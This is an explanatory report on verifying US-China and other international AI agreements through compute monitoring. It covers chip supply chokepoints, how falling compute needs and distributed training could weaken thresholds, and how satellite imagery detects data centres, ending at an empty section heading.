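# Verifying AI arms agreements when hardware chokepoints weaken

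## What verification is and why AI proposals count chips

Verification is how parties to an international agreement judge whether the others are keeping it. Arms-control treaties have depended on it for decades, and in the past few years researchers have begun to work out how it could apply to artificial intelligence. Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would train an AI system above a certain size. Neither government would simply take the other's word about what was happening in its data centres, so each would need something physical to inspect, count and compare with the other's reports. Most published proposals use specialised computer chips for this.

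Proposals count these chips because today's most capable AI systems need very large numbers of them, only a handful of firms can make them, and the buildings that house them are hard to hide. If a dangerous system came to need far fewer chips, or if its developers could spread them across many small sites, the two governments would need another way to check on each other.

### The vocabulary of checking

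Verification is the judgement that governments reach from the evidence monitoring gathers, such as satellite images, meter readings and inspectors' notes. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, defines the word more loosely, as one party's ability to attest to what another has done. It expects verification to catch violations, deter them, and let honest parties show that they are honest. Verification is also a matter of degree. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) uses "verifiability" to mean the extent to which states can tell whether the others comply with an agreement, and notes that the agreement's political prospects can depend on it.

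A declared site is a facility that its owner has reported under the agreement. An undeclared site is one that nobody has reported, either because the rules did not require it or because the owner is cheating. Confirming a declaration mostly depends on access to the site. Finding an undeclared site is harder because inspectors do not know where to look.

Verification is difficult mostly because AI is dual use, meaning the same technology can serve both permitted and forbidden ends. A data centre that trains a model to design medicines can also train one to attack computer networks, and the building looks the same from outside in either case.

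A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, after each batch. The final weights are the finished product, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Running a model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference. A single answer takes very little computing compared with training, but a popular service gives so many answers that inference also fills large data centres.

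Engineers measure the work of training and running AI in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single step of arithmetic such as a multiplication. "Compute" means the computing power used for this work, whether counted in operations or in chips. An agreement could set a compute threshold above which a developer must declare a project, accept monitoring or stop. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set one for its own purposes at 10^25 FLOP.

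To compare sites with different hardware, analysts convert each site's chips into H100-equivalents. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training. A site with 1,000 chips that each run at half that speed has 500 H100-equivalents. The conversion is rough because performance also depends on memory and the links between chips.

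A worked example shows why inspectors would focus on chips. A training run at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of H100 time, assuming each chip achieves 40 per cent of its top speed because chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data. About 29,000 H100s could supply that in 100 days. At roughly 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes.

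### Why compute is the thing to count

Ideally, an inspector would examine the model itself to find out what it can do. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers this not yet feasible as a way to convince another party, because techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not reliable enough and even developers struggle to establish many properties of their own systems. That leaves inspectors with the inputs to AI development, which are data, algorithms and compute. Of these, only compute is physical.

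Data and algorithms travel as files or in people's heads. So do finished weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a wallet. No border control can stop that, and destroying one copy proves nothing about the others. Compute differs in three respects that the Board sets out:

- It is detectable. Large-scale development occupies big clusters of machines in data centres, with power lines and cooling plant to match.
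- It is excludable. A supplier can refuse to sell a chip, and a state can seize it, so the same object that reveals a violation also offers a way to prevent one.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, their memory and the connections between them, and a treaty can therefore state its limit as a number.

The Board adds that compute is necessary, with the amount used to train frontier models doubling roughly every six months over a decade, and that few companies control enough of it to matter. The rest of the case for counting chips depends on these two points, which describe the industry as it stands now. Chips are physical objects, but satellites cannot pick out one chip the way they can a hundred thousand. The number of chips is also only a proxy for danger, and it stops being a good one if dangerous AI no longer requires many chips.

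The link between chips and capability may weaken for some systems and hold for others. A particular dangerous capability could require less computing power every year, while the most advanced systems still needed the largest clusters. Counting chips might then remain a good check on the newest systems but become a poor one on older systems.

### The chokepoints

A hardware chokepoint is a stage of the chip supply chain controlled by so few firms that someone could count or withhold its output. AI chips pass through several such stages.

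The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to make chips to other firms' designs. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, which mounts a processor close enough beside its memory for the two to exchange data at very high speed. This memory, called high-bandwidth memory, consists of chips stacked on top of one another. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate its production.

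Having several chokepoints helps verification because verifiers can check one company's records against another's. An H100 carries five working stacks of high-bandwidth memory. If the memory makers shipped five million stacks for that chip, at most a million H100s exist, whatever the packaging plant reports. A firm that wanted to hide production would have to falsify records at more than one company, usually in more than one country.

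These firms, however, are in the United States or countries friendly to it, and China is building its own supply chain. In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese firms had ordered few of the Nvidia chips available to them while building it, and guessed that they were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent has an interest in saying so. But even a lagging Chinese industry would make chips that TSMC's records don't cover, and counting them would require access to Chinese factories.

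### Three jobs for a compute-based regime

A regime built on chips has to keep new chips inside the system, find the chips outside it, and stop the monitored chips from being misused.

To keep new chips under monitoring, inspectors would record each one as it left the factory's packaging line, follow it through sale and shipping, and confirm that it arrived at a declared data centre and stayed there. The chokepoints make this feasible because inspectors need to work in only a few places.

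Finding chips outside the system means looking for everything the factory count missed, including hardware sold before the agreement began, smuggled shipments and output from secret production lines. If the world held ten million H100-equivalents and inspectors could account for 99 per cent of them, 100,000 would still be missing. That is more than three times the number needed for the 10^26 FLOP run in the example above. If improved methods cut the need to 1,000 chips, the missing chips would be enough for a hundred such runs at once.

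Stopping misuse involves finding out what chips are computing when they are where their owner reported them. One method relies on the firms that rent out computing power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a scheme in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the rental firm would confirm the notice before switching on the machines. The Board also notes that developers could evade the scheme by renting in a country outside it.

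Other methods put instruments in the data centre. Tamper-detecting meters could report the chips' energy use, and monitors on the cables could report the amount of data passing between them. Training a large model on many chips normally involves heavy, regular traffic, because the chips must keep combining their results, so these readings offer a clue to the kind of work under way. The Board points out that the readings cannot reveal the content of that work. To verify content, its members look to chips with verification built into their circuits, or to neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together.

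Experts disagree about how soon any of this could work between rivals. Harack and colleagues, who deliberately made pessimistic technical and political assumptions, concluded that states could verify rules on data-centre AI within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes combines simple verification devices in each data centre with a separate facility that both sides have checked, where computations can run without exposing anyone's secrets. They were much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates for hardware-based verification between states ranged from production at scale in two years, for tens of millions of dollars, to impossibility. One would expect such a wide range, because the equipment has never had to withstand a state determined to defeat it.

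The three jobs also depend on one another. Good meters in declared data centres achieve little if a violator can assemble a second cluster elsewhere, and a perfect register of new chips does not help if owners may run anything on them. Cheaper or more scattered AI would strain the search for outside chips first.

### Where diplomacy stands in late 2026

No agreement in force between rival states both limits AI development and provides an agreed way to verify the limit. The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI within their trade negotiations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a standing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and a channel for communicating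 about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that the White House had not made clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Such a channel carries whatever a government decides to report. It does not limit anyone's AI programme, and it gives the receiving state no new way to check whether a message is true.

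Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he described an understanding that humans should take part in any major military decision involving AI. His remarks, as AsiaOne reported them, do not make clear whether officials also held the promised November round. In the same week the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese customers rent capacity.

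That last step points to a problem with every chip-counting proposal. Because compute is excludable, Washington already uses it to compete with Beijing, and a joint register would require Beijing to disclose its holdings of the same goods that Washington is withholding. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible at present. He would have each country improve its own safety practice for its own reasons and exchange testing methods where that helps both. He also wants chip controls kept out of the talks. In his view, American officials could not simply trust a Chinese assurance, but a long technical conversation would show them whether their counterparts had thought hard about a risk. That is useful to know, but it falls well short of verification, and Sheehan concedes that it does not guarantee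 action.

Researchers have gone further than governments. On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by twelve authors, including Chinese and Western scholars. It examines how the two countries could turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. For example, a pledge to develop AI responsibly could become a claim that a particular data centre ran no training job above 10^26 FLOP in March. The paper divides verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which it treats as complementary. Plausible examples are audits, cryptographic records and metered data centres, respectively. According to the paper, the mechanisms differ in maturity, and any arrangement acceptable to both countries still needs research, trials and work with the authorities and companies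 concerned.

### Why chemical weapons, biological weapons and centrifuges

The best-known successes of arms control involved large objects in the open. When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers in 1972, each could count the other's silos using national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other sensing, used without the other side's help. A giant data centre is somewhat like a silo because it is also large and visible. A few racks of chips in a rented warehouse are more like a chemical workshop, so verifying them requires different precedents.

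Chemical weapons are made with the kinds of reactors, pipes and valves that pesticide makers use. Biological weapons can be grown in the fermenters that drug companies use for vaccines. Gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate one form of uranium from another, can produce reactor fuel or, with more passes, bomb material, and a plant big enough for a weapons programme can fit inside an ordinary industrial building. In all three fields, the forbidden facility may be small, its equipment is ordinary or close to it, and the legitimate industry around it has trade secrets to protect.

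States also dealt with the three in different ways, which makes the comparison more informative. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, but the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, does not. For centrifuges, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks how much uranium enters and leaves declared plants, and under newer agreements it also looks for signs of undeclared ones.

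AI is harder to inspect than all three in one respect, because a trained model can be duplicated by copying a file. Making another tonne of nerve agent, by contrast, takes more ingredients and risks discovery again. Inspectors who arrive after a training run has finished can seize every chip in the building and still be too late, because copies of the model may already be elsewhere.

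## How frontier capability could stop needing large clusters

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a limit on training compute works only if advanced models need clusters large enough for inspectors to find and monitor, and if models trained below the limit are harmless. More efficient training undermines both conditions, as do several techniques that improve capability while adding little to the training compute that counts toward the limit.

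Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research group that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. Much of the analysis of how compute limits could fail comes from MIRI, which also has an interest in defending its own draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains that draft, and its numbers are precise enough to test.

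The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and developers could do smaller runs without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and would have been illegal, while the largest runs have probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

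The draft would also require anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, they would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster small enough to escape monitoring would be too slow to break the ban in any useful time.

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, then in two years the same 16 chips could match the results of today's 10^24 FLOP run in under seven months, using about 10^23 operations. That run would fall below the ban's threshold. It would still need approval, but no monitor would be watching the chips.

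### More efficient algorithms

Algorithmic progress means reaching the same capability with fewer training operations. It can come from better model designs, better ways of adjusting the weights, or cleaner data. Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction a year, which Anson Ho and others estimated in 2024 from language models dating from 2012 to 2023.

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, a project that needs N chips today will need N/r^t chips after t years, assuming it runs for the same length of time. Going from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 10,000 would take ln 10 / ln r years, or about 2.1 years at r = 3.

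Several newer estimates of algorithmic progress are faster. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho's best guess was 10× a year including post-training, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 50×. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took models from 2023 to 2025 and, for each capability level, fitted a line through those that had reached it with the least compute so far. One way of combining the lines gave 16× a year and another gave 60×, and the author expected about 20× for the following year. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gets around 1.6× a year with data and model size held fixed.

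| Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability | From 100,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents | From 100,000 to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (Gundlach) | 4.9 years | 19 years |
| 3× (Scher and colleagues) | 2.1 years | 8 years |
| 10× (Epoch AI, best guess) | 1 year | 3.8 years |
| 20× (MIRI) | 9 months | 2.9 years |
| 50× (Epoch AI, top of the interval) | 7 months | 2.2 years |

The last column ends at the cluster limit in MIRI's draft. Those figures assume that the gains continue down to a cluster of that size, which is doubtful.

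The estimates differ so much because the data are poor. Many developers do not publish their training compute, and models reach top scores on each benchmark too quickly for anyone to track one level of skill for long. Ho's earlier work also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given date, which he now calls clearly false. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better on a broad test of knowledge than GPT-3, which used the same training compute. This more direct comparison gives a rate of 2× to 5× a year.

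Prices have also fallen fast, but that is a different trend. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025 an OpenAI reasoning model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a doctoral-level science exam, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

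That is the price of running a finished model, not a measure of the compute used to train it. It also reflects hardware costs and competition. Roodman and Bye found that the price falls 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, possibly because the first firm to reach it can charge a premium. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to separate the causes by looking only at open models, to control for competition, and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That left an algorithmic gain of around 3× a year, which *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares with a guess of about 4× from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

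An inspector looking for small clusters needs to know whether these gains apply to small clusters. Researchers measure an advance by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs C operations to reach some level of performance and the new method needs C/f, the gain is f. An advance is compute-independent if f is the same at every scale, and compute-dependent if f grows with C, in which case it mainly helps large runs.

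Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold total gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small language models one at a time and measured how much more compute the weakened versions needed. At small scale, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and published figures for improvements they did not test added less than another factor of ten.

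They then compared the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer's advantage rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold as they raised the target performance, which required more compute. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they attributed 88 per cent of the progress they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer and a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data, two changes whose benefits depend on the amount of compute.

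If these findings are right, someone with a few dozen hidden chips has gained far less from a decade of research than a large laboratory has. But the largest model tested had 29 million parameters, and applying the findings to frontier models means extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation that Ho calls heroic. The experiments also leave out most of the effect of better data, which Ho thinks explains an important part of the progress.

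*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) is less reassuring about small clusters. The researchers trained small GPT-style models at two sizes, with and without selected techniques. The compute-independent techniques together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. The compute-dependent ones made the smaller models worse but came close to breaking even at the larger size. The paper concludes that hardware restrictions might slow progress but could not prevent all of it. The two sets of results are compatible, since a 3.5-fold gain is valuable to someone with few chips even though it is far smaller than a 22,000-fold one.

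A limit on compute might also slow the invention of better methods, because researchers need chips for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 for pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. It estimates the operations and hardware behind each innovation from the original paper. Researchers could have developed about half of them under a cap of 8 H100s. Nine needed almost no operations because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and can be tested in a short trial, though that trial may need a large machine.

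The catalogue covers only published successes, and usually only the first paper on each, so it omits failed experiments, later work to prove a method at scale, and anything that closed laboratories keep secret. It may therefore understate the hardware that research needs, although researchers under a cap would find ways to use less. The requirements have also been rising. If the trend continued, the median innovation of 2028 would use hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, so a cap might slow research more in future than it would have in the past. MIRI's draft would restrict research into more capable AI directly, so it does not depend on a hardware cap to slow that research.

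### Post-training and longer reasoning

Pre-training once took 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, so the operation count was a reasonable guide to what the model could do. A 2025 article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI explains that the count has become less reliable because developers now add reasoning training, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces the approaches that succeed.

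OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The company's o1, which according to the article was probably built from GPT-4o with reasoning training, scored 77 per cent when it had plenty of time to think. The extra training probably used less than a tenth of the original pre-training compute. In the article's judgement, spending the same compute on more pre-training would have achieved almost nothing.

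A compute threshold counts all these operations equally. Two models with the same total can therefore differ greatly in capability, and a limit that regulators set when pre-training dominated may allow more capable models than they intended. A company's best model is also not always the one that used the most compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

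Reasoning models often do better on hard problems when they run for longer. This extra computation happens after training, so it is not included in a count of training compute. Tools such as web search and code execution also improve performance without further training. A treaty would have to monitor inference to cover these gains.

How much harder that would be depends on how much inference a dangerous task takes. Barnett points out that if it takes a lot, perhaps only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those. If it takes little, inspectors would need to watch small clusters too. He is particularly concerned about models that can automate AI research, because they could find more efficient algorithms through inference alone, and the rates in the table above would then be too slow.

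### Distillation and open weights

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". In its classic form, the student learns from the scores the teacher gives every possible next word, which carry more information than its top choice alone. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capability using about 3 per cent of the compute. In a related technique, a strong model writes training material for a weaker one.

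Most compute rules count the operations used to train the student but not those used to train the teacher, and often not those the teacher used to generate training data. The EU's AI Act counts generating synthetic data, whereas the 2023 US executive order, since revoked, did not. A treaty could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but inspectors would then have to establish where the training data came from, which may be hard to prove once a strong model's output is saved as ordinary text.

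Distillation, however, requires a teacher model. It helps smaller developers reproduce an existing capability, but does much less to create one that no model has yet. An agreement that stopped the largest training runs would therefore also slow the development of better teacher models, though existing ones would remain available.

Open weights reduce the need for large clusters further, because once a developer has published them, nobody else has to pay for the training. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and then run on only a few. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reported that the best open models able to run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, so the gap in practical work may be wider.

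A training threshold does not restrict a model that is already in circulation. Barnett considers this the main reason to act before anyone trains a dangerous model. After that, inspectors would have to control inference on every cluster able to run it, which he thinks could be prohibitively difficult.

### Training spread over many sites

The methods discussed so far reduce the compute a developer needs. Distributed training needs roughly the same total but divides it among several places, so Barnett's first condition, that training requires a cluster inspectors can find, may no longer hold.

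When a model is trained on many machines, each machine usually holds a copy of the model and works through its own share of the data. After every batch, the machines combine their adjustments so that all the copies stay identical. This works inside a data centre, where connections are extremely fast, but it would be far too slow over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, this way over the internet would take 5,000 years.

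In low-communication training, sites rarely exchange updates. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, then the sites combine their updates into one model and start again from it. The best-known version is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication). *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes the sites as "islands" of poorly connected machines that repeat this cycle over many rounds. Because the copies drift apart between exchanges, the combined model may be worse than one trained at a single site.

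*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) reports that these methods often reduce the need for synchronisation by as much as a factor of 500. It distinguishes two kinds of user. A large company may link its own data centres because one site cannot get enough electricity, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5. Volunteers and start-ups may instead pool machines that belong to many people. The company's sites are still large enough to find, and the volunteers usually advertise what they are doing. A government that used the same methods in secret would be a greater threat to a treaty.

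The public runs have grown quickly. INTELLECT-1, a 2024 project with machines on several continents, trained a model of about 10 billion parameters. Nous Research followed with Consilience, at 40 billion, and described it in *The Next Phase of Psyche* as the largest distributed pre-training run up to then. Covenant-72B reached 72 billion in early 2026, and Macrocosmos then announced distributed training at the hundred-billion scale in *Orion-100B*. These models are still small compared with the leading ones. Kryś and colleagues found that the early examples did worse on benchmarks than ordinary models of similar size, although their developers had mainly wanted to show that the method worked.

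Rahman (2026) argues in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that recent advances could let developers do frontier-scale training on scattered hardware instead of in large data centres, and that some may arrange that hardware to escape registration and monitoring. He recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory and computing power of unregistered clusters.

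MIRI has changed its draft accordingly. The original rule covered any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips counted as one cluster if they were in the same place, if the connections between their machines carried more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they were working together over a network. MIRI chose 25 gigabits because it is slower than the links in AI data centres but faster than almost any home connection. The original draft therefore already made distributed training illegal, but the ban was hard to enforce because an owner could deny that a small site was working with others.

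The new definition also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s. In the standard low-communication method, every site must hold the whole model, so the site with the least memory limits the model's size. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of a secret run at frontier scale and require five times as many sites.

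More sites mean more purchases to hide and more technicians who might report the project, so MIRI relies on whistleblowers and chip tracking alongside the memory limit. MIRI considers a successful secret run highly unlikely, but that judgment depends partly on locating nearly all existing chips when the treaty begins and on a simulation that extends published experiments to larger scales than anyone has tried. The memory limit would also become less effective if developers learned to divide one model efficiently among poorly connected sites, which Kryś and colleagues list as an open research question.

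### A fixed danger and a moving frontier

A company with a million chips can also use a more efficient algorithm, and it then gets a better model than anyone with a thousand chips. So none of this means that the most advanced AI will soon come from small clusters.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If a frontier project uses 100,000 H100-equivalents today, its successor after 2.1 years of such growth would need about 2.9 million for a run of the same length. If efficiency tripled each year, today's capability would by then need only 10,000. The frontier would be more concentrated than it is now, even though today's capability would have spread to many more developers.

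Spending so far fits that picture. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, doubts that there is a distinct AI resource to control. He says AI compute is just distributed computing. On that view, a treaty on AI chips would be an attempt to regulate something used throughout the digital economy.

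Kryś and colleagues expect large pools of chips to remain decisive. They think low-communication methods change how developers use compute without reducing the amount they need, and that the largest companies can quickly adopt any such method that works. Mueller's description suits a model that runs on a home graphics card. It is less convincing for the largest training runs, which draw well over 100 megawatts and look likely to remain limited to a few organizations for the foreseeable future.

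A single compute threshold cannot track both the growth of frontier training runs and the decline in compute needed for a given capability. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP because frontier training has grown so much. Raising it makes sense if the rule is meant to pick out the newest and largest models, but a rule meant to keep a particular dangerous capability out of reach would have to lower its threshold every year.

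An agreement to test frontier models before release could therefore rely on monitoring large clusters for some time. A ban on models with a particular capability, such as designing biological weapons, would come to require monitoring ever smaller clusters. A complete halt like MIRI's would face the same problem as the ban, because once the frontier stops moving, the compute needed to match or slightly exceed it can only fall. A halt might slow that fall by cutting off better teacher models for distillation and the gains that appear only at large scale, but Barnett's catalogue suggests that it would not stop the fall.

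Verification equipment will take time to build as well. Ansari cites an estimate that governance mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely, or five and a half years in the fastest case. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, one that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents today would take about 240 by then.

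## Finding hidden computing sites as they shrink

A site with 240 H100-equivalents would draw about a third of a megawatt, roughly as much as a large supermarket, and inspectors would have no address to start from. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine the "breaking point" of each search method, the size below which a site is too small for that method to find. Both work at the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group concerned with threats to human survival. They compare sites of several sizes, assuming about one kilowatt per chip.

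| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Cooling equipment outside | Others with a similar electrical load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Long rows of chillers or cooling towers | Smelters, large cryptocurrency mines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Paper mills, chip factories, hospital campuses |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Common commercial chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
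| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Mid-size businesses that run day and night |

Several draft agreements set their limits within this range. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and others, would ban clusters that can perform more than 10^19 operations a second (about 10,000 H100s) and require a licence above 10^17 (about 100 H100s). Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sets its ban at 100,000 H100s and its licensing threshold at 1,000. A search method that worked at 10,000 H100s but failed at 1,000 could therefore support both bans, but neither the licensing rules nor MIRI's limit of 16.

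### Satellite images

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its catalogue of AI data centres lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories. These are cooling equipment (usually rectangular units with fans on top, beside the building or on its roof), a row of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, analysts searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, then matched the buildings they found there to a known Amazon site in Indiana.

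The largest sites are easy to see in satellite images. Colossus 2 in Memphis holds about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and has 946 MW of power capacity for its computers, according to Epoch AI. The grounds of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, cover about 3.5 square kilometres. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. An agreement about the moving frontier can rely on satellites as long as this growth continues.

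Images also give a rough idea of how much computing a site can hold. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so a site's cooling capacity helps indicate its computing capacity. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each, measured the fans and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit document gave almost the same figure. Where Epoch AI had other evidence of a site's power, its estimates were 77 to 118 per cent of the reference value, although it had tuned its estimation model partly on those cases. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can still make an estimate badly wrong, as it did at first for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin.

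Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the data-centre industry, argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips in a building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* accepts that the images cannot show hardware indoors, but defends them as an independent check on construction and approximate capacity. It deals mainly with sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. It notes that smaller sites may occupy existing buildings in cities and be hard to recognise in images.

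Koopmanschap and Barten describe how computing sites become harder to detect as they shrink. A 10 MW site usually gets rid of its heat through cooling towers, which evaporate water, or through a large water-cooled chiller plant. Such equipment is economical only above 5 to 10 MW. The computers need a building of only about 2,000 square metres, and in the United States just 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. Three per cent of several million buildings is still many, but a data centre's towers stand in tall arrays on the ground, unlike the small rooftop units on some other buildings.

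A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents no longer has cooling towers. Manufacturers' standard designs for 1 MW use air-cooled chillers, long boxes that also serve hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container, and its cooling units resemble the packaged air conditioners on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings. A better camera would not help much to identify these sites, because their equipment is ordinary.

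Infrared images also show heat. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run and need cooling constantly. They think governments could use both visual and infrared satellites to find data centres within a year. But they doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from others, so inspectors would still have to find out what a detected building was for.

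### How firm the 10 MW limit is

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single open study for the size below which satellites fail to identify data centres. That study, published by Joshua Clymer in 2025, presents a classifier, a program that distinguishes data centres from other sites. It identified every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

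Four misses are not much evidence. A classifier that caught half of all small sites would still miss four in a row one time in 16. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit for this classifier could be nearer 4 MW. The facts about cooling equipment independently support a change somewhere around 5 to 10 MW, but they do not show exactly where it occurs. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the figure rests on one analysis and is not a lower bound. They say that more effort might reveal smaller sites and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not reflect.

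The limit also assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents with full confidence, although they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. They also say it is very uncertain how much concealment could achieve. States that try to hide sites would be the main concern for a treaty, so 10,000 is better read as an estimate of what open-source researchers can find among undisguised sites.

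Newer chips do more work per watt, so a limit expressed in megawatts becomes less useful over time. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site now has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, 10 MW would support about 8,400 H100-equivalents today and 23,000 by then. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold a year, the two trends together would cut the power needed almost fivefold a year, and a project that takes 100 MW today would need less than 10 MW in about a year and a half. The chip trend comes from one site's projection, and it matters for hidden sites only if their owners can get the newer chips.

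### Aircraft and electricity records

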